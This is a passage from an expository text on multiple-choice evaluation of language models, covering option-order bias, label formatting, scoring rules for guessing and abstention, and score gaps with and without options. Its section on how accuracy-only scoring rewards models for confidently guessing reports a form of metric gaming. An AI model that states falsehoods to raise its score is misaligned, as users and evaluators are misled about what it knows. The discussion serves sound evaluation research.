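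**Credit only for answers that are correct in every order** removes most lucky guesses, but it also lowers scores for occasional errors. If a model gives the wrong answer 2% of the time on questions it knows, it gets all four rotations right only 92% of the time, and its score falls from 60% to about 55%. The rule also doesn't remove informed guesses. A model that always picks the most famous city will choose Sydney in every rotation of the Canberra item and get no credit, but it will get full credit for a country whose capital is its most famous city.

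**Statistical removal** estimates the model's preference for each letter and divides it out. In PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, the model answers a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, in all rotations. For each letter, PriDe averages the logarithm of the model's probability over the rotations. Each option appears once under each letter, so its content affects all the averages equally, and any differences between them reflect the letters. In the Canberra and Sydney example, the method recovers the factor of 1.5 in favour of A, and dividing by it restores the odds of 55 to 45.

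For questions outside the sample, the tester asks once and divides each letter's probability by the model's average preference for that letter in the sample. With four options, this takes only 15% more questions than an ordinary test. However, the method needs the letter probabilities and assumes that the preference is about the same on every question. Fei and colleagues avoid rotating the options by estimating each model's position preference together with its ability, which requires results from many models.

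Ok and colleagues compared PriDe, which statistically removes the model's preference for certain letters, with a reversal method that asks each question in one order and its reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the highest product. The average gap between the best and worst letter for the correct answer fell from 16.7 points to 9.6 with PriDe, 8.2 with reversal and 5.3 with PriDe followed by reversal. A variant with a different estimate of the preference reduced it to 4.6.

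The two methods narrowed this gap by similar amounts but affected individual answers differently. PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged, and 15.4% of model pairs still swapped ranks between rotations, the same share as without any correction. The reversal removed about a third of the flips and lowered the share of swapped pairs to 10.6%.

The reversal method cancels a preference that changes steadily from A to D, because each option appears once near the front and once near the back. It can't cancel a preference for the outer options over the inner ones, since A only changes places with D, and B with C. It also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by 2.8 points. A lower flip rate therefore doesn't prove that a test result is better, and testers should report accuracy beside it.

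For a strong model on a test of several hundred items, balanced keys and one shuffled rerun are usually enough, so most testers don't need the remedies that take more computation. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, compares the original and shuffled runs with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions the model got right in one run and wrong in the other. The paper also checks whether the model chooses all letters equally often, which makes sense only if the keys are balanced. If either check shows a clear difference, or if the models are small and their scores are close, the tester should run all rotations.

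Reordering the options does not remove clues in their content. Ovcharov hid the text of 400 Ukrainian law questions and moved the correct option to each of the four positions. Average accuracy stayed within 2.2 points of its level in the original order, because the models were recognising the correct option by its content.

### Labels and punctuation

Rotating the options also does not remove the effect of how the labels are written. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested this effect on questions about images in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*. They combined four sets of labels (capital letters, lowercase letters, numbers and Roman numerals) with four ways of marking the label, such as "A." or "(A)", and three ways of separating the options. This gave 48 versions of each question, all with the same meaning, and they controlled for option order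 in every version.

The ranking of seven open models often changed between formats. In the most extreme case, LLaVA-OV moved from second-lowest to first, with a difference of nearly 50 points between two formats. Newer models' scores varied less. On one of the tests, the range was about 4 points for both GPT-5.2-mini (67.6% to 71.8%) and GPT-5.2-nano (57.2% to 61.4%). Larger versions of a model weren't always more stable than smaller ones.

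One cause is how models divide text into tokens. Some split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the plain "A" token that they should answer with never appears in the prompt. Models with this problem often lost accuracy in the affected formats. The four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 always kept the letter as a separate token, and its accuracy varied least among the seven models. Gu and colleagues prevent a similar mismatch by putting a space before each label in the list, so that the letter is the same token there as after "Answer:".

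A tester can't try 48 formats on every test, but running two or three on a sample takes little work. If the models' order changes from one format to another, the difference in their scores is too small to support a ranking. The published results should include the exact prompt, down to the spaces and punctuation, and the method of reading the answer.

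## Scoring rules for guessing and for declining to answer

The usual rule gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Other rules deduct points for mistakes or let a model show how unsure it is. They matter most when a model has partial knowledge of the answer, which the standard correction for guessing does not account for.

### Partial knowledge

Suppose a model knows half the answers on a four-option test and can rule out two wrong options on each of the other questions. It guesses half of those correctly and scores 75%. The correction for guessing lowers this to 67%, which is still above the 50% of answers the model knows. A second model that knows 67% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would get the same score.

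The extra 17 points come from partial knowledge. On average, the correction gives a third of a point for each question where the model has narrowed four options down to two.

Whether that credit is fair depends on the purpose of the test. A model that is split between Canberra and Sydney as Australia's capital has learned more than one that also considers Melbourne and Hobart, and a test of how much a model has learned should reflect the difference. But the first model will still give the wrong city half the time, so 50% is the right figure if the tester wants to know how often a model can supply a fact. Total scores can't separate the two models, so the tester has to collect more than a single choice per question.

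### Negative marking

*Negative marking* deducts points for wrong answers and gives 0 for no answer. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace its standard form to 1924. With *K* options, a wrong answer costs 1/(*K* − 1) points, which is 1/3 of a point for four options. A blind guess is then worth nothing on average:

1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0

A guess between two remaining options earns an average of 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1/3, or +1/3. If a model answers every question, its average mark equals its chance-corrected accuracy, so this negative marking makes a difference only when a model leaves questions unanswered.

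The same calculation works for any penalty. If an answer has probability *q* of being right and a mistake costs *t* points, the expected gain from answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*)*t*

This is positive only when *q* > *t*/(1 + *t*). The table shows this threshold for several penalties. The last two columns apply those penalties to the model that knows half the answers and can narrow the rest to two options.

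| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Score if it guesses on the rest | Score if it declines the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | −150% | 50% |

The standard penalty of 1/3 doesn't discourage informed guesses. It also gives different scores to two models, or two students, with the same knowledge if one is more willing to guess. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) reports that cautious students leave questions blank even when guessing would raise their score on average. It cites one study that nevertheless recommends a higher penalty, because that study found that the gain in precision outweighed the disadvantage to cautious students.

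### An "I don't know" option

A model can decline only if the tester gives it a way to do so. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on two four-option tests, GPQA and the medical test MedQA, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. For mathematics problems without options, it told the models they could write "I don't know" instead of a number. One version of the mathematics prompt deducted 100 points for a wrong answer, so answering raised the expected score only if the answer had a more than 99% chance of being right.

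Unlike "none of the above", "I don't know" is never the correct answer. If "I don't know" and wrong answers both earn 0, choosing "I don't know" never scores higher than guessing.

How a tester offers an alternative to guessing can matter as much as the points it earns. Eltahir and colleagues' reading test included questions whose correct answer was missing from the list. The highest rate of wrong answers for any model on these questions was 56% when the list included "none of these" and 98% when only the instructions allowed "none".

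### Scoring stated probabilities

A tester can also ask the model for the probability that each option is correct. The *Brier score* adds up the squared differences between these probabilities and the truth, which counts as 1 for the key and 0 for each distractor. Suppose a model gives Canberra 60%, Sydney 30%, Melbourne 10% and Hobart 0%. Its score is

(0.6 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.26

Lower is better. A perfect answer scores 0, equal probabilities for all four cities score 0.75, and certainty about a wrong city scores 2.

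A model gets its best expected score, which here means the lowest, by reporting its actual probabilities. If it gives Canberra and Sydney a 50% chance each, reporting that scores 0.5 whichever is right. Reporting 100% for either one scores 0 if right and 2 if wrong, for an average of 1.

Suppose a model has narrowed a four-option question to two options, one of them correct, and gives each its actual probability of 50%. If the Brier score is rescaled so that equal probabilities on all four options earn 0 and a perfect answer earns 1, this response earns 1 − 0.5/0.75, or a third of a point. Guessing between the two options earns the same on average under the standard correction for guessing, but the score on each question depends on luck. The Brier score gives a third of a point every time, so the total is less noisy.

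Confidence-based marking is a simpler version, in which the model picks an answer and one of three confidence levels. From the lowest level to the highest, a correct answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points respectively, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. The middle level gives the highest expected score when the model's confidence is between 67% and 80%, and the top level does so above 80%.

Both methods need probabilities that reflect how likely the model is to be correct. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, small open models almost always reported confidence close to the maximum, even though they answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly when told never to decline. A model may therefore get a poor Brier score because it misjudges what it knows, rather than because it knows little.

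### Elimination scoring

In *elimination scoring*, the model lists the options it believes are wrong. For a question with *K* options, one version gives 1/(*K* − 1) points for each distractor the model eliminates and deducts a full point if it eliminates the correct answer. With four options, a model that eliminates two distractors and stops earns 2/3 of a point. If it also eliminates one of the last two options at random, it ends with either 1 or −1/3, so guessing lowers its expected score from 2/3 to 1/3.

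This version gives 2/3 of a point for partial knowledge, twice as much as the standard correction, which helps explain why it raises students' average marks. Vanderoost and colleagues tested an adapted rule meant to prevent that rise. In the study, 683 medical students took one exam with negative marking and another with elimination. Average marks were similar, but students left fewer blanks under elimination and seemed to guess less. Those who answered a questionnaire also reported less stress under elimination, but only about a quarter of the students responded.

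Such rules are rare in exams for people, partly because they cause stress. Balepur and colleagues argue that this is no reason to avoid using them on language models.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared these rules on 31 models, using questions from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Negative marking and confidence-based marking ranked the models in much the same order as plain accuracy did. Elimination and Brier scoring changed the ranking more than those two rules did, and more than rewording the ordinary prompt did.

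The result for negative marking is partly arithmetic, because models rarely declined to answer on ARC and MMLU, and negative marking can't change the order of the models if none of them declines. The paper presents the larger changes as evidence that the rules measure different abilities, but they could also come from trouble with an unfamiliar task. Weaker models contradicted themselves more often, for example by eliminating the option they had chosen under the ordinary rule.

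The study also tried a rule under which the model learns when its answer is wrong and can try again for fewer points. Of all the rules, this one gave the ranking closest to LLM Arena's, a site where users vote for the replies they prefer. This is a reason to use it to predict user preferences, which depend on much more than factual knowledge.

### The argument that accuracy teaches models to guess

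Scoring rules can also affect how developers build models. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that right-or-wrong marking is one reason models confidently state falsehoods. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced their paper, gives the example of a model asked for a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty, so developers who choose models and training methods by accuracy will tend to favor guessing.

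The paper itself, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for an answer with factual errors. The researchers argue that a few separate tests of false statements won't help while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to state a penalty in the prompt, as some exams for people do, including India's engineering entrance exam. (The paper misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

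The argument applies to short-answer tests too, as the birthday example shows. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive to guess is stronger in multiple choice, where a guess raises the expected score even if the model knows nothing, than in a test without options, where the model must have some idea of the answer. The paper also notes that the incentive affects a model directly when developers train it on a benchmark's questions.

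In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of penalties on SimpleQA's 4,326 short-answer questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini would score higher under any penalty above about 0.08 points per mistake.

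GPT-5-mini also had higher accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%, when the prompt told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should guess if unsure. Only about 9% of its additional answers were correct, so declining those questions had mostly been sensible.

The next table shows average points per question for four larger models. The last column is from a separate run in which the prompt stated the scoring rule.

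| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

With a penalty that the prompt doesn't mention, Claude Opus 4.5 rises from fourth place to second, though its small lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance. When the prompt states the penalty, all four models score higher and Claude is last again. Scores under an unstated penalty partly reflect how cautious the models are by default.

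In another test, meant to reduce false statements, the model answered each question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, this method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. All four models improved in the same way.

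These experiments show that a model can score higher on accuracy than another model and still make more false statements. They used finished models, so they don't show how much of the models' guessing comes from the way developers score them.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

The proposal works only if models adjust to the penalty. In Kalai and colleagues' results, the four large models nearly always declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but they didn't decline enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

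*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a more sceptical reply, tested 12 versions of small open models on short-answer questions, using Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average to 91%. But when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, the models declined fewer questions, by 0.8 percentage points with that line and 5.5 points without it.

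The models therefore responded to the wording and hardly at all to the stakes. A high rate of declined answers doesn't show that a model is following the rule, but a tester can check by repeating the questions with different penalties. A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at a low penalty and then answer it at a higher one.

Even when the prompt gave the probability that a candidate answer was correct, these models barely took the threshold into account. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better when given the probability, but still hardly adjusted to the threshold when answering questions themselves. The study tested no models with more than 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't contradict the results for leading models.

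Training on stated thresholds helped only partly. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, one model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the easier threshold of 30%. At 75% it answered 1%, but it answered more than 93% when the researchers added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words".

A tester can instead apply the threshold outside the model. In the study, each model answered every question and then estimated how likely its answer was to be right. The researchers adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers whose adjusted estimates were above the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this scored better than the "I abstain" line for all 12 models. But when they adjusted the estimates on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the score at 75% was worse than declining every question.

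Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge the limitation that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use, but the tester then has to decide how serious a mistake would be.

### When plain accuracy is enough

If every model answers every question and only their order matters, plain accuracy is enough. With a penalty of *t*, a model with accuracy *p* scores

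*p* − *t*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *t*)*p* − *t*

This always rises with *p*, so no penalty can change the order. Kanzow and colleagues reach a similar result for the 21 scoring rules they reviewed. When people answer every question, the expected score under each rule is a linear function of how much they know. But on five-option questions, the expected score of someone who knows half the material ranges from −60% to 92%, depending on the rule.

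The tester should tell the models to guess when unsure and check that they do. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, that instruction cut the share of questions GPT-5-mini declined to answer from 63.2% to 1.5% and reversed the ranking of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini.

If some models still decline to answer, or if mistakes have serious consequences in the intended use, the tester should publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers. Readers can then calculate a score for any penalty *t* by subtracting *t* times the wrong share from the right share, although models might have answered differently if they were told the penalty in advance.

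## The same questions with and without options

Models usually score lower when they must answer the same questions in their own words, without seeing the options. The drop ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 points, and a few models do better without options. A multiple-choice score is therefore a poor estimate of how many questions a model could answer without options, unless the tester has also measured the drop.

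### What a fair comparison needs

Both versions of the test must use the same questions, because different questions could be easier or harder, as they could in the EduArt comparison of formats. Each question must also make sense without its options and have only one correct answer. The tester has to allow for lucky guesses, faulty answer keys and mistakes in grading the free-form answers.

These errors can produce a large gap on their own. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest scores 70% on four-option questions. Without options, it scores 54% if the grader wrongly rejects one in ten of its correct answers. The gap is 16 points, even though the options helped the model only by letting it guess.

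With four options, blind guessing adds 20 points to the score of a model that knows 20% of the answers and 5 points to the score of one that knows 80%. The same raw gap between scores with and without options can therefore mean very different things for weak and strong models.

### How large the gap is

In an early comparison, *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) gave 100 Chinese questions about pregnancy and infant care to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small model ChatGLM-6B, with and without options. People graded the free answers. All three models did better with options. The correlation between answering a question correctly with options and without them was 0.39 for GPT-4, 0.70 for GPT-3.5 and 0.33 for ChatGLM.

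Li and colleagues call these correlations remarkably low, but blind guessing alone would keep them below 1. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options would have a correlation of 0.80, and one that knows 30% would have 0.69. Lucky guesses could explain most of the gap between GPT-3.5's correlation and 1, but the other two correlations are too low to be explained this way.

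The most recent large comparison used current events. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about the day's BBC reports in six languages and let them search the web. On one day in April 2026, the researchers asked each of 150 questions twice, once with five options and once with none. This gave 850 pairs of answers rather than 900, because Gemini 3 Pro was tested on only 100 of the questions.

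The chatbots scored 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three models graded the answers. Correcting for guessing lowers the score with options to 83.6%, which leaves a gap of about 13 points. The drop was largest for the weakest model, GPT-4o mini (22 points before correction), and smallest for Grok 4 (13 points) and Gemini 3 Pro (11 points).

Lucky guesses account for much more of the gap when models know few of the answers. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, removed the options from GPQA and turned 500 short-answer questions from SimpleQA into four-option questions. Models from 2024 and 2025 averaged about 48% with options and 23% without. Correcting for guessing lowers the 48% to 31%, so about 8 of the 25 points remain. The remaining gap might be slightly larger if Ackerman had counted refusals as wrong answers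 instead of leaving them out.

Chandak and colleagues tested models on the 126 GPQA Diamond questions that were clear without their options. Removing the options lowered accuracy by more than 20 points across the models, and the best models then scored only about 60%. Blind guessing would account for 10 points of the drop for a model with that score.

The gap on MMLU is smaller. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested five leading models on matched versions of MMLU questions, and they scored 9.2 points higher with options than without. If they scored about 90% with options, blind guessing would explain about 3 of those points.

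*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* provides the largest set of matched questions, with 11,842 items in four formats. Each item has three wordings per format, and a model must get at least two of them right to pass. The small model GLM4-9B passed 47.7% of the items as multiple choice, 62.6% as true/false, 24.8% as fill-in-the-blank and 26.6% as open-ended questions.

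Under this two-out-of-three rule, a blind guesser would pass 16% of four-option items if it guessed afresh each time, and 25% if it always repeated its first guess. Correcting for these rates lowers GLM4's multiple-choice score to 38% or 30%, respectively, still 4 to 11 points above its open-ended score. The gap would be larger for items with more than four options. The corrected true/false score is 25%, close to the open-ended score.

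The largest gaps come from calculation problems. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* used the same 670 problems in both formats. The table shows scores with four options, corrected for guessing, and scores without options, counting any value within 20% of the reference answer as correct.

| Model | With options, corrected | Without options | Gap |
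|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 55.7% | 29.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.1% | 29.6% | 21.5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 42.7% | 21.9% | 20.8 points |

Faulty answer keys inflate these gaps. The questions come from an earlier benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench, which generated them from 67 templates. The researchers checked the templates and found defective keys in 19. Removing those 19 raised scores by 6 to 18 points without options, but by only 2 to 6 points with them. When the key is wrong, a model that calculates the right value gets no credit without options, but with options it may still choose the keyed answer if that is the closest one listed. The remaining gap of 12 to 27 points is a better estimate than the figures in the table.

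Without options, the models also had to write a program. This probably did not handicap the stronger models much, since they did about as well with a program as in ordinary prose on another set of problems. For the weakest models, the researchers treat the gap between scores with and without options as an upper limit on the effect of the options.

### Where the gap disappears or reverses

Gringras found no significant difference between scores with and without options on a set of factual-recall questions. The scores were 1.0 point apart, but the experiment was not precise enough to show that the formats were equivalent. Models did better without options on two tests of behaviour, by 4.8 points on BBQ, a test of social bias, and by 19.6 points on a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear. A program marked the multiple-choice letters and a model marked the free answers, so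 these differences could come from the marking as well as the format.

A small model can also do worse with options because of their order. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) had three open models judge how urgently each of 60 patients needed care, based on descriptions of the patients. The four options ran from monitoring at home (A) to going to an emergency department (D). The researchers also tested every other way of assigning the options to the letters.

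| Model | Options in original order | Average over other orders | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 78.9% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 72.8% | 68.3% |

The smallest model scored 16.7 points higher with free answers. It often recommended seeing a doctor within a few weeks (B) when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours (C). Reordering the options removed nearly all of the difference, so the low score reflects the original layout more than the model's medical knowledge. The other two models did better with multiple choice, and reordering explained only part of that advantage. Qwen's difference between the formats wasn't statistically significant.

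Larger models can show the same reversal. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite their earlier experiment with an asthma emergency. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to reply with a letter, and in 100% when they answered freely. Two Claude models did not show this gap. The experiment had only 25 trials per condition, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

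Triage questions differ from most knowledge questions because they have only a few possible answers. Two model graders matched each free reply to one of the same four levels of urgency, so a lucky guess could succeed in either format. For half of the patients, two of the four levels were acceptable. Leaving the options out of the prompt therefore removed much less help than it would on a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?"

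Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) describe another apparent reversal in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. They tested 21 models on exam questions altered in several ways. Most did much worse than on the original questions, but the medical model MediPhi scored an average of 3.8 points higher on the altered Polish questions.

MediPhi's gain came from questions in which "None of the answers is correct" replaced the correct option, not from free answers. It answered 58% to 61% of the altered questions correctly in Polish and 16% to 20% in English, apparently because it overused that option in Polish. The best model averaged 63.1% on the study's open-ended questions, but the study reports no multiple-choice scores for those same questions, so we can't tell how much the options helped.

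### Why models do better with options

**Blind guessing** is the easiest explanation to check. It explains about 3 of the 16 points in the news comparison and about two thirds of the gap in Ackerman's study. It can't explain the gaps on the environmental-science problems, which remain large after correcting for guessing.

**Elimination** lets a model use related facts to rule out wrong options. To prevent this, Suzgun and colleagues gave each question wrong options close to the truth, such as similar figures. But when they turned off web search in their main experiment, models scored 51% to 61% on five-option questions about news more recent than their training data, compared with 20% for blind guessing.

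The models must have inferred many of those answers from general knowledge. Some questions also asked about older facts, such as when a Turkish district was founded. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment without search and without options, so it doesn't show how much of the 51% to 61% depended on seeing the options. Studies of choices-only accuracy show that options can help a model even when it can't see the question.

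**Working back from the options** lets a model turn an approximate answer into an exact one. Models in the environmental-science study got credit for wrong calculations this way, and some wrote that their own result wasn't on the list. The same could happen with a factual question. A model that only remembers that Australia's parliament moved to Canberra "in the 1920s" can choose 1927 from a list that also contains 1901, 1913 and 1942.

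The options also inflated scores on problems with several parts, because a model could choose the right letter even when its program got one part wrong.

Options can legitimately help a model by **clarifying a vague question**, because the model may know the facts but not which answer the tester wants. One news question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%, while English sources gave 10% to 12%. A model that answers "about 11%" agrees with the English sources, and it could learn only from the options that the tester had a different figure in mind.

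Chandak and colleagues removed vague questions, which largely rules out this explanation for their results. Ackerman's averages allow a rougher check. After correction for guessing, the gap was about 6 points on SimpleQA, whose questions were written to have a single short answer, and about 10 points on GPQA, whose questions were written for multiple choice. Vague questions may account for some of that difference, but GPQA also requires more reasoning.

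Strict or lenient grading can create or hide a gap between scores with and without options. The three graders in the news comparison came from different companies, and switching between them changed the overall score by less than a point, so one unusual grader can't explain the result. But all three used the same reference answers, and if those were too narrow, all three could have made the same mistakes. They would have to reject about 15% of correct answers to create the whole 13-point gap. Feng and colleagues found that answer matching withheld even more credit than that on a test with incomplete reference answers, so people need to check the grading in the news comparison.

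This uncertainty does not apply to the environmental-science problems, because a program compared the numerical answers with reference values. Widening the accepted range from 5% to 20% of the reference value raised scores by only 2 to 4 points, so strict grading explains little of the gap.

Grading is a bigger problem in the Polish study. Medical experts accepted 220 of 743 free answers, and the model judge accepted 270. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.649, which implies that the judge accepted about 16% of the answers the experts rejected and rejected about 15% of the answers the experts accepted. With these error rates, a model that can answer 30% of the questions would score about 37%, and one that can answer 80% would score about 71%. The judge would overrate weak models and underrate strong ones, making the gap between the formats look too small for weak models and too large for strong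 ones.

A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. In some, the reply answered a reasonable reading of the question that the original options would have ruled out. In others, the model added a wrong detail or invented a medical term by mixing Polish with English or Latin. The experts paid attention to such errors, while the judge's decisions depended more on how closely the reply resembled the reference.

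These studies suggest that luck, vague questions and grading don't explain the whole gap. Much of the rest probably comes from models eliminating wrong options or working backward from the choices, but none of these studies measures how much each contributes.

### Comparing models and measuring one model

All six chatbots in the news comparison kept the same rank without options, whichever model graded the answers. The weaker ones generally lost more points, so the differences between models grew. Removing the chance to guess blindly would also widen the differences without changing the order, since guessing helps weak models most.

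Two models of similar strength change order when one benefits much more from the options than the other. On the environmental-science problems, DeepSeek-V4-flash was about 11 points ahead of GPT-5.5 with options, after correction for guessing. Removing the options lowered its score by 18 points more than GPT-5.5's, leaving it 7 points behind.

Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models, many of them with similar scores, and found several significant changes in rank. Models from companies that mainly build chat products, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to rise when they answered without options. Some open models fell, including a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Smaller changes may be noise, since a score of 60% on the 126 questions from GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about 4 points.

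The researchers suggest that the models that rose had more training for conversation. The multi-format study gives experimental evidence that training can have this effect. It compared two versions of GLM4-9B given the same amount of extra training. One practised only on multiple-choice questions, while the other saw 30% of the questions in all four formats.

| Version of GLM4-9B | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
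|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.7% | 26.6% |
| Multiple-choice training only | 53.2% | 26.6% |
| Mixed formats, questions chosen at random | 51.6% | 30.7% |

The version trained only on multiple-choice questions ranked first on that format but did not improve on open-ended questions. A developer could therefore raise a model's multiple-choice ranking without improving its answers to open-ended questions.

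If two models' scores on a multiple-choice test are far apart, the higher-scoring model will probably also get more of the questions right without options. If the scores are close, or if one model may have had much more practice with the format, the tester should compare the models on free answers before ranking them.

Estimating how much one model knows is harder, because there is no standard number of points to subtract from its multiple-choice score. After correction for guessing, the gap is about 8 points in Ackerman's study, 13 in the news comparison and up to 27 on the environmental-science problems with sound answer keys. The tester has to measure the gap for each model and subject.

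A sample of the test may be enough to measure the gap between formats. Suppose a model answers 300 suitable questions in both formats, and gets 20% right only with options and 4% right only without them. The gap is 16 percentage points, with a standard error of √((0.20 + 0.04 − 0.16²)/300), or about 2.7 points. People should check some of the grading, since a larger sample doesn't correct a grader's systematic mistakes.

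### The objection that users rarely ask multiple-choice questions

Balepur and colleagues argue that a standard test should either resemble what people use language models for or measure skills those uses require. Multiple choice doesn't resemble typical use, since by their estimate over 90% of queries ask a model to produce something, such as code, an essay or an explanation. They draw a comparison with graduate admissions, where multiple-choice exams are becoming less common because the scores don't fully predict how well students will do.

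The usual reply is that a knowledge test doesn't have to imitate use, just as an eye test is useful even though nobody reads rows of unrelated letters in daily life. Balepur and colleagues partly accept this, conceding that multiple choice may test basic skills that users need, particularly reading comprehension and checking objective facts. They also cite a study of another collection of conversations that found only 6.3% of queries were factual questions of any kind. Short-answer tests of facts are therefore also unlike most use, and how often users ask something doesn't show which format measures knowledge better.

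*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* tests what models know about Kiswahili and English that matters for teaching children to read, without trying to imitate how models would be used. Its multiple-choice questions test whether a model can tell forms apart, such as whether "dh" in a Kiswahili word stands for one sound or two, and its short-answer questions test whether the model can produce a form or term. Its developers want to know whether models can write practice texts for children, and they regard this knowledge as necessary for that task but not sufficient.

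Low scores on such a test are more informative than high ones. Qwen3.5 9B, a model small enough to run on a tablet, scored 91.7% on the English questions and 51.9% on the Kiswahili ones. The Kiswahili score is a good reason not to rely on it for Kiswahili lessons, but the English score doesn't show that it can write a suitable English text. That would require a separate writing test.

The reply only works if the score reflects knowledge, so the gap between the formats is a stronger objection to multiple choice than its rarity in conversation. Balepur and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the model chooses an option and then explains its choice. A model that picks Canberra "because it is Australia's largest city" would get the letter right but give a false reason. But someone would have to grade the explanations, which brings back the difficulties of grading open-ended answers.
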